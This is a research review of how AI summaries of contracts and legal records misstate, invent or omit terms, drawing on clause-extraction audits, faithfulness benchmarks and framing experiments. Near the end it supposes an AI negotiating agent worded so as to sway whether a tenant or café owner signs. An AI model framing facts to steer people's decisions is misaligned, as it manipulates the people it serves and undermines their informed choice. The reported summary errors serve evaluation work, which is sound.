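Netflix's cancellation clause made payments non-refundable only "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". In its version, GPT-4 dropped these words and wrote that Netflix couldn't refund payments. A subscriber who lives where the law requires a refund in some circumstances might not ask for one.

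The Wall Street Journal's subscriber agreement required most disputes to go to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The simplified version left out subscribers' right to take complaints to state or federal agencies. It also changed the meaning of "equitable relief", which covers court orders to do or stop doing something rather than pay money. Another clause let the newspaper change its terms, but changes took effect only if it told subscribers. The simplified version implied that the newspaper could act entirely on its own.

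Amazon's terms, as recorded by the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, provide that "the risk of loss and title for such items pass to you" when Amazon hands a parcel to the carrier. GPT-4 summarized this for customers as "they are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery", which keeps the transfer of ownership (title) but omits the transfer of risk. A lawyer might infer the transfer of risk from the transfer of ownership, since an owner usually bears the loss of their own property. A customer waiting for a missing parcel is unlikely to make that inference, even though the transfer of risk could cost them money.

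Other simplifications omitted that Airbnb collected users' friend lists, changed "consequential" damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits) to "follow-on" damages, and wrongly suggested that a company needed a user's active consent.

Compression alone does not explain these errors, because several of the clauses barely shrank. The Netflix clause lost 16% of its words and the newspaper's clause on changing its terms lost 26%. A Spotify disclaimer became slightly longer, but its legal meaning still changed because GPT-4 had replaced precise terms with loose ones. Allowing longer summaries would therefore fix only some of the problem.

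The researchers also tested summaries of a whole document, Spotify's terms of use. They listed 11 "traps" for unwary consumers in the terms, then looked for them in summaries by ChatGPT and Claude. Both summaries conveyed most of the important information but had gaps, and the models' strengths differed enough that the researchers thought the two could complement each other. Because they judged the summaries by eye, the test is better evidence that summaries can miss traps than of how many they miss.

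Arbel and Becher's abstract reports that the tools turned college-level contracts into texts that fifth-grade students could read. According to the digest, this was the best model's result. The average improvement across models was about one and a half school grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read. If the digest is right, the abstract generalized the best model's result to all the tools, a mistake that people can easily make too.

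### An audit of 510 contracts

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran a much larger test on CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts had marked the passages belonging to 41 types of clause, such as caps on liability, renewal terms and non-compete promises. Four models read each full contract three times and, for every clause type, had to copy out the relevant passages, including exceptions and conditions, or report that the contract had no such clause. This produced 249,252 answers to compare with the experts' markings.

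A model can fail at two stages. It can be wrong about whether the clause exists, or find the clause and get its content wrong. Two rates describe the first stage:

- false-acceptance rate = clauses wrongly reported as present ÷ all clauses that are absent
- false-rejection rate = clauses wrongly reported as absent ÷ all clauses that are present

For the second stage, another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as judge. It compared each clause that a model had correctly detected with the experts' version and labelled it as supported or contradicted. The content-error rate is the share that it labelled as contradicted. Yadav and Gurugubelli also calculated a "Risk Direction Index", which indicates whether a model tends to add conditions or drop them:

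index = (% of content errors that add a condition − % that omit one) ÷ 100

A positive index means that additions outnumber omissions.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Content errors, all clauses | Numeric clauses | Obligation clauses | Date clauses | Direction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 29.5% | −0.024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 29.7% | +0.161 |
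| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 29.0% | −0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 35.1% | −0.190 |

The paper's figures imply that an average contract has about 13 of the 41 clause types and lacks the other 28. At the rates in the first two columns, Gemini 3 Flash would report about five clauses that aren't in such a contract and miss fewer than one that is. Llama 3.3 would report about two false clauses and miss more than two real ones. GPT-5.2 falls in between, with about three false clauses and one or two missed. A model that reports more clauses misses fewer but also reports more false ones, and the better balance depends on how the reader will use the answer.

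The content errors vary more by clause type than by model. All four models did far worse on numeric clauses, such as caps and minimum purchases, and on obligation clauses than on dates. Error rates for basic facts, such as the parties' names and the governing law, fell in between, at 36% to 47%. The obligation group includes 27 of the 41 clause types, and error rates vary widely within it. The models' average error rate was 43% on clauses that let a party leave without giving a reason and 89% on clauses about services that continue after the contract ends.

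Part of the explanation is that an expiry date is usually a single value that a model can copy, while an obligation can have a trigger, a limit and two exceptions, any of which the model may get wrong. For numeric clauses, Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that models fall back on typical values from their training, such as a liability cap of $5 million or $10 million, even when the prompt contains detailed guidance. This fits the hidden-clause experiments, but the paper doesn't establish it. The guidance explained which clauses count as a cap, not how to copy the amount, and many clauses in the numeric group contain much more than a number.

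GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 have almost the same overall rate of content errors, 51.8% and 52.1%, but they tend to make different errors. About 21% of GPT-5.2's errors added a condition and, judging by its index, only about 5% omitted one. For Qwen3, about 24% omitted a condition and fewer than 4% added one. Yadav and Gurugubelli consider adding conditions safer than omitting them in work where missing an obligation has serious consequences, because reviewers can see an addition and reject it. That is reasonable for a lawyer with the contract open, but a tenant who reads only the summary can't tell that a condition was added and might turn down a good lease because of it.

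### What "52% hallucinated" means

The models in the audit were copying out clauses under 41 headings, not writing summaries, and the judge counted each clause as a single success or failure. A model could return five correct qualifiers and still fail the whole clause because of a sixth. These figures therefore don't show that half the statements in an AI contract summary are false.

The judge's rules required the two versions to match in their core facts, numbers, dates, exceptions, and use of words like "shall" and "may". Any condition in one version also had to appear in the other. This standard is sensible for a legal database but stricter than most consumers need.

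The judge also received the experts' version of the clause but not the contract. Suppose the experts had marked only the café's duty to pay for repairs, and a model returned that duty together with a later sentence requiring the owner to approve each repair. The judge would have to record an added condition, even though the sentence is in the contract. Because the prompt required every condition and cross-reference, some of the text GPT-5.2 appeared to invent may be contract text that the experts had marked elsewhere or not at all. Similarly, a false acceptance may be a real passage under the wrong heading. For example, a model may mistake a passage that rules out certain types of damages for a cap on liability, although the passage sets no maximum.

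The judge classified 62% to 71% of all content errors as scope errors, a loose label that Yadav and Gurugubelli describe as reflecting the wrong aspect of a clause's meaning. Wrong numbers, dates, duties and all other errors besides scope and added or omitted conditions made up at most about 12% of GPT-5.2's errors, affecting about 6% of the clauses it found. Qwen3 omitted conditions in about 12% of the clauses it found. These smaller figures are probably closer to the rate of errors that a reader would recognise as misstated terms, but the judge gave each error only one label, so a scope error could also include a wrong number.

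The scope errors can't all be harmless either, since inspecting a machine is different from inspecting a café. Humans did not check the judge's labels, which the paper lists as a limitation, so it is hard to know how many of these errors would matter to anyone. Simply subtracting them all would be too generous a reading of the evidence.

The ranking of clause types probably carries over to summaries better than the percentages do, because the same judge applied the same rules to every type and the gap between dates and obligations appeared in all four models. Some of that gap must come from longer clauses giving a strict judge more chances to find a mismatch, but longer clauses also give a summariser more to get wrong. A reader who can check only part of a summary would do better to check the caps and duties than the expiry date. However, the contracts were all American and commercial, and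 consumer leases may be more uniform and so easier for a model.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

General summarising tests give much lower error rates than the contract audit. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of unsupported content from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Llama 3.3 70B had an error rate of 16.4% there and 56.5% in the audit. Contracts may well be harder than ordinary documents, but a gap this large must also partly reflect differences in the tasks and judging standards.

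The most widely quoted current figures come from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software and ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents. Vectara switched to harder documents as models improved, so its newer rates can't be compared with its old ones. A mid-2026 table on the website CodingFleet gives error rates on the harder test of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The documents include legal ones, but these are not rates for contracts. The small GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more faithful summariser.

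If contract summaries failed independently at GPT-5.5's rate, someone who approved ten contracts from summaries would have about a 62% chance of reading at least one summary with an unsupported statement (1 − 0.907¹⁰). Many such statements would be trivial. Models have scored lower on other tests, however. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models stayed faithful to a supplied document between 62% and 74% of the time. Those models, which include GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are older, but the difference in scores is probably due as much to what each test counts as a failure.

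Newer models have improved most clearly at reporting that a document lacks something. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* (August 2026) used 204 questions to test whether models would make up evidence for a figure that a long document doesn't contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% (about four failures) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4% (about 38 failures), so choosing a recent model doesn't guarantee a good result. The test resembles asking for the liability cap in a contract without one, and the best results suggest that this kind of invention is now rare when the question is direct. Summarising is slightly different because nobody has asked about the cap and the model chooses what to mention.

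*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve passages of law and use them to answer questions. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, hallucinated on up to 46.6% of questions that required explaining a rule, while GPT-5 had consistently low rates and reached 0% in several settings. The systems had particular difficulty with questions containing a false assumption. Signing tools that take questions may face the same problem, since a tenant may ask "When do I get my cleaning fee back?" about a fee that isn't refundable.

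Hallucinations appear to be much more common in longer tasks. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents doing legal work, even the best system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, hallucinated at least once in 89% of its runs. Each run has many steps where an error can occur, so this figure can't be used as the error rate for a half-page summary. It is more relevant to an AI agent that has to keep track of a whole negotiation and then describe the result.

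Invented legal citations have also persisted. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. But citing cases from memory is a different task from describing a document provided to the model, which newer models have done well.

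Newer models probably invent terms less often, at least when they receive the whole contract. There is less reason to be confident that they also alter terms less often. A score for refusing to make up a missing figure doesn't measure whether a summary keeps "reasonable" in "reasonable cleaning costs", and the general summarising tests don't report dropped qualifiers separately. The contract audit does, but the strongest models it tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which more capable models have since replaced.

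## Omitted terms

Suppose the café's hire contract also contains this clause:

> This agreement renews for a further three years unless the Hirer gives written notice at least ninety days before it ends.

A summary could report the monthly fee, the deposit, the repairs and the inspections correctly but leave out the renewal. If the machine costs £200 a month and the café misses the deadline, it will owe another £7,200 for a machine it may no longer want.

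A reader can catch an altered or invented term by checking the summary against the contract, but an omitted term leaves nothing in the summary to check. The café's owner could check every statement against its clause and still not learn about the renewal. The owner will know that a half-page summary of a thirty-page contract leaves things out, but can't tell whether the missing part is the address for notices or a three-year commitment.

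Omitted qualifiers are somewhat easier to catch than omitted clauses. Without its qualifier, the remaining sentence is too broad, as with the supplier's ten-day deadline, whereas the other sentences in a summary usually stay true when a whole clause is missing.

The terms most at risk of omission are probably those that rarely apply but are expensive when they do. Such a term often appears only once, and its conditions and dates take many words to state. The reader may also never notice that it is missing. A café that keeps its leased machine for ten years has no reason to discover that the summary left out the renewal clause, so it won't complain to the software company.

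Software also has trouble detecting these omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues made 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, in which one summary contained a particular fact and the other left it out. The facts included 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. The best existing method they tested for telling the two apart scored 0.640, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Their own method scored up to 0.825. It requires someone to choose the fact to check, then changes that fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes.

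A language model can also accept an incomplete summary because it gets the main point right. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on Korean court work, includes a summary of a judgment that a contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to decide. The summary gave the outcome but omitted the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. A legal expert rejected the summary, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted it.

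### Counting what is missing

Precision and recall measure errors and omissions separately. Precision is the share of a summary's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the content it should include that it does include. For example, a summary of a contract with 20 material terms might make 12 statements, of which 11 are correct and each convey a different material term. Its precision would be 11/12 (92%) and its recall 11/20 (55%).

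precision = 11 ÷ 12 = 92%

recall = 11 ÷ 20 = 55%

The summary makes one wrong statement and fails to convey nine material terms. Deleting the wrong statement would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 55%. A summary with only the five safest statements would also have perfect precision, but its recall would be 25%. Error rates based only on the statements in summaries, such as Vectara's, therefore don't measure how much the summaries leave out.

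High recall on each term can still leave most summaries incomplete. If a summariser conveys each of the 20 terms correctly with probability 0.95, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it conveys all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a contract has 20 material terms and a summariser has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, about two summaries in three would miss or misstate at least one term. At 99% per term, 82% of summaries would get every term right. Raising that share to 95% would require about 99.7% per term.

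A product's average recall doesn't determine how often a signer sees every term. If each contract has 20 terms, average recall is 95%, and omissions are independent, about 36% of summaries will be complete. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult contracts, more than 36% of summaries will be complete. But if every summary leaves out exactly one term, average recall is still 95% and no summary is complete.

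### What models leave out of litigation records

Some of the most detailed evidence on omission comes from lawsuits. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising the records of 100 American civil rights cases. The records ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with 20 cases at each of five lengths. By comparison, a thirty-page lease might have 20,000 tokens. Legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, had already written a summary of each case. A summary typically takes them one to four hours to write.

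The researchers compared the summaries using 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The list came from *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan et al., 2026), a set of tests on professional writing tasks. The researchers gave the models the whole list in their instructions, so the models didn't have to infer which subjects mattered.

For each item, an AI model extracted the facts from the model's summary and from the expert's, and then matched them. Precision was the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary also contained, and recall was the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary contained. On items with a single answer, a partly matching answer earned half a point. The results for six of the models, with scores out of 100, were:

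| Summaries by | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest records | Recall, longest records | Words, shortest records | Words, longest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 405 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 543 | 536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 614 | 779 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 584 | 767 |
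| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 960 | 840 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 290 | 318 |
| Experts | – | – | – | – | 470 | 1,339 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by leaving out important information, since ten of the 12 had precision about ten points or more above their recall. The exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made more statements that the experts hadn't made but missed fewer of the experts' facts. Someone about to sign might therefore reasonably prefer them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall.

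Recall fell for every model as the records grew, while precision mostly held steady or rose. The word counts partly explain this. The experts wrote almost three times as much about the longest records as about the shortest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only 38% more. The instructions asked for a summary that wasn't excessively long, and the models may have applied roughly the same length standard to every case. Asking for more words might not be enough, though, because among the commercial models longer summaries didn't score better overall. The longest records also exceeded the input limits of some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers cut the end off each document.

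The models did well on facts with a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three of the settlement items. A settlement is a contract, so some of the worst scores were on the items most like contract terms. But only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these scores are rough. Settlements also tend to appear near the end of a record and aren't mentioned again, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. The café's renewal clause would have the same disadvantage.

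In most cases, the experts also included facts outside the checklist, about seven per summary. The models chose very different ones. GPT-4.1 scored highest for overlap with the experts' choices, at 17.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.3. Some of the models' choices may have been just as good. But these results give little reason to expect a model to select, unprompted, a fact that matters only because of the particular case or reader.

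### Reading in pieces

Dou and colleagues also split the records into 16,000-token pieces. A model read the pieces in order and updated its answers to the checklist after each one. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the summaries of the five best models, and almost 37 points higher for settlements. But a filled-in checklist has no length limit, so some of the improvement must come from not having to write a short summary.

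The method also collected more facts that the experts hadn't included, and early mistakes persisted as the model moved through the record. In a test on 40 cases, Qwen3 30B-A3B, reading in pieces, left blank 15 items that the experts had covered and filled in 188 that they hadn't. GPT-4.1, reading whole records, left 49 blank and filled in 107. For contracts, reading in pieces looks like a promising way to gather candidate terms, provided that a later step removes the errors and reconnects clauses with their definitions.

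### How far the litigation results carry over

GAVEL's precision scores understate the models' accuracy, because a true statement counts against precision if the expert left it out of the reference summary. In one case, software that searched the documents directly reported a settlement term under which each side paid its own legal costs. The expert's summary didn't mention costs, so the term was labelled a hallucination, although it may well have been in the settlement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision score of 66.6 therefore doesn't mean that a third of its statements were false.

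The scoring software also made mistakes. When trained students extracted the checklist facts from the same summary, their answers matched one another at 83.6 out of 100. The best open model the researchers tried for this step matched the students' answers at 69.2. Even a perfect summary would probably have scored well below 100, so the gaps between models, lengths and items are more informative than the absolute scores.

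Omission isn't the main failure in every such test. Ruan et al. tested 15 models on 11 professional tasks and found that the models could cover the required subjects, but that what they wrote was far from correct. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro again, scored 33.4 out of 100. Some of the disagreement between tests may come from how failures are classified, since a scorer can count a dropped qualifier as either an omission or an error.

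A lease is also shorter and better organised than the motions and rulings in a lawsuit, so the fall in recall with length matters more to a company with a folder of related agreements than to a tenant with one lease. The weakness on terms that appear once and have several parts probably does apply to leases.

### When a model says there is no such clause

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real commercial contracts from CUAD, the collection behind the 510-contract audit. It asked about 41 types of clause, one at a time. For each question, the model received the whole contract and had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". "No related clause" was the right answer in about 70% of cases.

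In tests on contracts that contained the clause in question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that it was missing 1.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5% and GPT-4.1 7.1%. The highest error rate was 30.6%, for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model that law firms can run on their own computers to keep documents confidential. The uncompressed version had an error rate of 24.8%, which fell to 11.0% when it reasoned step by step before answering.

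The average contract in the test contains about 12 of the 41 clause types. At these rates, GPT-4.1 would wrongly mark about one clause per contract as absent. The compressed Qwen3 would do this for nearly four clauses per contract, and Gemini for one clause in every seven contracts.

A model can rarely give a wrong "no related clause" answer and still perform poorly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, never made this error, but it had one of the lowest overall scores, probably because it returned text even when the contract had nothing relevant. Yadav and Gurugubelli found a similar trade-off in their audit.

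Incomplete answers were much more common than outright denials. The paper doesn't list recall, but it gives two scores that combine precision (P) and recall (R) with different weights:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

GPT-4.1 scored 0.641 on F1 and 0.672 on F2, which implies a recall of about 69%. It failed to return the full passage for about 31% of the clauses that were present, but reported only 7% as absent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were about 29% and 1%. An answer failed if it didn't cover everything the legal annotators had marked, and some of the missing words may not have mattered. But a model that copies only "renews for a further three years" from the renewal clause has left out how the café can avoid the renewal.

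*OmitEHR*, a study of hospital summaries, grades each fact as absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. A similar scale for contracts would help distinguish clauses that a summary omits from those it mentions too vaguely to act on.

Rare clauses had the worst results. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of around 0.9 for the parties and the governing law, but close to zero for joint ownership of intellectual property, uncapped liability, and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing, which the café's summary left out. These scores may rest on few examples, because some clause types appear in only a handful of the 102 contracts. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) reports how many contracts contain and lack each type of clause, so readers can judge which results are reliable.

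Every question in ContractEval named the clause to look for, but a request for a summary doesn't. A model that misses the renewal clause when asked about it directly is unlikely to include it unprompted, so omission rates are probably higher in summaries than in ContractEval.

### Do newer models omit less?

The models in GAVEL and ContractEval date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results for late-2026 models on either test. The nearest substitute is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. It has 120 private tasks in which an AI agent receives a set of files and produces legal work. In a public example, the agent has to report which contracts of a company being acquired restrict a change of ownership or a transfer to someone else. AI judges mark the work against a list of criteria, and a task counts as complete only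 if the work meets all of them.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16.3%. Completion rates are much lower because failures compound across the criteria in each task. If the criteria were independent and each task had 35 of them, a 96.3% pass rate would produce about 27% complete tasks (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27).

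A failed criterion can mean a wrong answer or a missing one. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate run of the same test, helps to distinguish them because it also checks for statements that the files don't support. The leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, failed 5.6% of the criteria, which would be more than one failure in every two tasks even if each task had only ten criteria. It made a seriously misleading unsupported statement in only about one task in 33. Most of its failures therefore didn't come from invented statements, and omissions are a likely cause, along with weak analysis.

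The systems that cover the most aren't always the most reliable. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, compared with 94.4% for Astra for Law, but made 1.68 seriously misleading unsupported statements per task. A signer choosing between them would weigh a slightly lower risk of a missing term against a much higher risk of an invented one.

In one run described in *Parthenon Law* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 had to report on the financial promises in a set of loan agreements. It opened all seven documents and searched them for the relevant terms, but its memo omitted two caps, of 15% and $7.5 million, and the formula for EBITDA, the measure of earnings on which such promises often depend. The run was chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

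Even a strong model can leave out points that specialists think worth raising when it is given only a single clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a Japanese legal model, tested Claude Opus 5.5, a strong 2026 model, on one contract clause at a time. Opus received the clause with a description of the client's situation, and had to list the risks and negotiating points and then redraft the clause. A lawyer-supervised committee had made three to six points about each clause in its official commentary, and Opus covered 47.8% of them. However, Opus marked its own answers, the task was closer to advice than to summary, and another committee might have made other points.

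### Do AI summaries omit less than human ones?

People leave things out of summaries too, including the volunteers who reduced a privacy clause to "Reddit shares data with third parties". The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, is the main direct comparison with lawyers. Law firms supplied 20 documents, each with a model answer and a request for a summary. Four commercial AI tools and a group of independent lawyers received the same instructions. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel scored highest, with 77.2%, followed by Harvey's tool (72.1%), Vecflow's Oliver (62.4%), vLex's Vincent AI (58.9%) and the lawyers (50.3%).

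The scores roughly measure recall. The firms' answers contained 197 required points, about ten per document. An AI judge passed or failed each summary on each point, and the score was the share of points passed. CoCounsel missed or misstated about two points per document and the lawyers about five. Padding and false statements on other subjects did not lower the score.

This favours long answers, and Vals AI found that longer summaries generally scored higher. The lawyers tended to write the shortest answers. The report suggests that they lacked information they would normally have, such as who would read the summary and why. However, CoCounsel included the expected points in short summaries, so length alone can't explain the lawyers' low score.

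Some of what the lawyers left out would have mattered to a client. In a separate task, they correctly answered that a contract could be terminated for breach, but didn't mention that in some circumstances the party at fault had a period to fix the breach. All the AI tools included this qualifier. But when the tools were asked to extract every warranty disclaimer in a document, none of them found all three clauses.

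The vendors had more control over the comparison than the lawyers did. Each vendor chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw its product before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the summarising task after Vals AI had written the report, with no reason given. At least one of the vendors was also a Vals AI customer. The withdrawal makes the four remaining tools a poor sample of legal AI products in general, though it doesn't change their scores. They averaged 67.7%. If a fifth tool had scored 40%, the average would have been 62.1%, still above the lawyers, but not every tool would have beaten them.

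The report gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points for each score, which is one standard error if the 197 points are independent. CoCounsel's lead of 27 percentage points is far too large to be chance. Vincent AI's lead of 8.6 is less than two standard errors of the difference, and points from the same document probably aren't independent, which would make the true uncertainty greater.

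The answer also depends on who writes the human summaries. The lawyers in the Vals study took an average of 39 minutes per answer across three tasks, one of them summarising, and some documents in the study ran to hundreds of pages. The experts who wrote the summaries used by Dou and colleagues spend one to four hours on each and follow strict guidelines. Their summaries contained a great deal that the models left out, but GAVEL can't show who omitted less overall, because it uses the expert's summary as the correct answer. A fair comparison would give people and models the same word limit and have other lawyers decide in advance what each summary must contain.

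The evidence supports only the claim that in early 2025 good AI tools covered more of the required points than ordinary lawyers writing brief summaries. The lead has probably grown, since models have improved and lawyers working unaided presumably haven't. The follow-up study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, compared AI products with lawyers on legal research rather than summaries, so it doesn't test this. No comparable evidence shows that AI summaries are more complete than those of a specialist who has several hours and knows the client's plans.

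## How wording and emphasis change what readers accept

A summary can state every material term correctly and still influence, through its framing, whether the reader signs. Framing is the summary's wording, order, tone and emphasis. Two summaries differ only in framing if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true while the other is false.

Suppose the hire contract lets the café cancel at any time for a £400 fee. "You can cancel at any time for £400" and "Cancelling will cost you £400, whenever you do it" differ only in framing. Two longer summaries also differ only in framing if one states the fee beside the right to cancel and the other states it eight lines later.

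If a contract charges a fee for cancelling, a summary that says "You can cancel at any time" and never mentions the fee contains an omission. The sentence is literally true, but most readers would assume that cancelling is free, and reading the summary carefully wouldn't correct them. Adding "free of charge" to the sentence would make it an altered term.

Persuasion by argument gives readers reasons for a conclusion, so they can examine the argument and reject it. For example, "You can cancel at any time, so there is little risk in signing" makes a claim about risk that the contract doesn't contain, and the owner of a café that may close in the spring could reasonably disagree. Framing is harder to resist because readers seldom see how else the same terms could be worded.

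These distinctions are less clear when the reader is in a hurry. Someone who stops after three lines won't see a fee mentioned on the eleventh, so a complete summary has the same effect on them as one that omits the fee. The distinctions are still useful for judging the research, because several experiments on "framing" also changed the facts.

Framing can influence people's decisions. They may respond differently to the same sum depending on whether it is described as a gain or a loss, give extra weight to whatever they read first, or react to a cheerful or worried tone. Plain language can also make them trust the company that uses it. Researchers have studied all of these effects, though mostly outside contracts.

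### The same offer as a gain or a loss

The closest legal evidence comes from research on lawsuit settlements, in which one side usually pays and the other drops its claim. In *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, Korobkin and Guthrie (1994) ran nine experiments with nearly 450 people to find out why litigants reject settlement offers.

*Decision making in civil disputes* (Gilliland and Dunn, 2008) describes one of these experiments. Participants imagined a car accident that had cost them $28,000. Their lawyer expected a court to award either $10,000 or $28,000, depending on how the judge interpreted a clause in an insurance policy. The insurance company had made a final offer of $21,000.

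One group learned that the $28,000 consisted of $14,000 in medical bills, which their health insurance had already paid, and a car worth $14,000. The offer would leave them $7,000 ahead after they replaced the car. For the other group, the bills were $4,000 and the car was worth $24,000, so the same offer would leave them $3,000 short. In the first group, 90% said they would probably or definitely accept, compared with 64% in the second.

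Korobkin and Guthrie explained the gap with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average value, but prefer the gamble when the certain outcome is a loss. The group that would end up ahead took the certain money, and more of the group that would end up short chose to risk a trial.

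However, the two groups received the same offer in different circumstances. Gilliland and Dunn object that the outcomes themselves differed, so framing alone can't explain the result. Someone who is $3,000 short of the price of a car has an ordinary reason to hold out for more. The experiment shows that readers' finances can affect how good the same offer looks to them, which is slightly different from showing the effect of wording.

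Gilliland and Dunn varied the wording of settlement offers while keeping the facts constant. They gave 170 psychology students at the University of Adelaide four disputes, each with $20,000 at stake, including a contract dispute between business partners. The other side offered to settle for $10,000, and the student's lawyer estimated a 50% chance of winning at trial. Students suing for the money read either that they would "receive" $10,000 "in compensation" or that they would "lose" $10,000 "in income". Students defending a claim read either that they would keep $10,000 of new income or that they would pay $10,000 in compensation. The researchers described the possible trial results in matching terms, then repeated the experiment with 408 more students.

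| Share accepting the settlement | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plaintiffs | 77% | 49% |
| First experiment, defendants | 70% | 43% |
| Second experiment, plaintiffs | 75% | 50% |
| Second experiment, defendants | 63% | 49% |

Changing a few words changed acceptance by 14 to 28 percentage points. The results also help interpret a 1996 experiment by the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski, in which 82% of plaintiffs but only 45% of defendants chose to settle. His plaintiffs always read about gains and his defendants about losses, so either the wording or the role could have caused the difference. When Gilliland and Dunn varied the two separately, wording had a consistent effect, but the effect of role depended on the dispute. In the dispute between business partners, defendants were more willing to settle than plaintiffs.

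An AI negotiating agent could easily make the same change in wording. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about a £1,200 deposit, and the landlord's software offers to return half. The tenant's agent can report "You would get £600 back" or "You would lose £600". Both are accurate, and the tenant has to decide whether to accept the offer or continue a dispute with an uncertain result.

### Who changes their mind?

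In the second experiment, Gilliland and Dunn also asked the students to estimate their own chance of winning. The lawyer had put it at 50%, but their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. These estimates predicted acceptance much better than the wording did, but the wording still had an effect after the researchers accounted for the estimates.

The researchers used the estimates to calculate how the students valued the money. If v is the value a person attaches to a sum, and that person weighs probabilities at face value, a student who reads about gains should settle when

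chance of winning < v($10,000) ÷ v($20,000)

The best fit for this ratio was 0.634, so a $10,000 gain felt 63.4% as good as a $20,000 gain. Students who read the gain wording therefore tended to settle if they thought their chance of losing at trial was above about 37%, compared with about 48% for those who read the loss wording.

On these averages, the wording would change the decision of a student who put the chance of losing between 37% and 48%. If the students' estimates followed a bell curve, about one in five fell in that range. Under either description, a student almost certain of winning would refuse and one almost certain of losing would accept.

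The loss wording had less effect than prospect theory predicts. According to the theory, students who saw it should have gambled even when they thought they would probably lose, which would mean a threshold above 50%. They behaved almost as if they were simply comparing averages, so most of the difference between the two wordings came from extra caution under the gain wording.

This mechanism doesn't imply that gain wording always encourages people to sign, but in some cases it should. Suppose the café has set aside £600 for repairs. Without a maintenance contract, it has an even chance of needing a £600 repair or none. The contract costs £300 and covers everything. "You keep £300 for certain" should make the contract more attractive than "You lose £300 for certain", provided the summary describes the alternative in the same way.

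Now suppose the café already has this cover, and a company offers to replace it with a contract under which the café pays for each repair. Signing is now the gamble, so describing both options as gains should make the café less likely to sign. A company that wanted more signatures would therefore need different wording for different contracts. It might have more success with a generally pleasant tone, which could work even when neither option is a gamble.

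### AI summaries that change the tone

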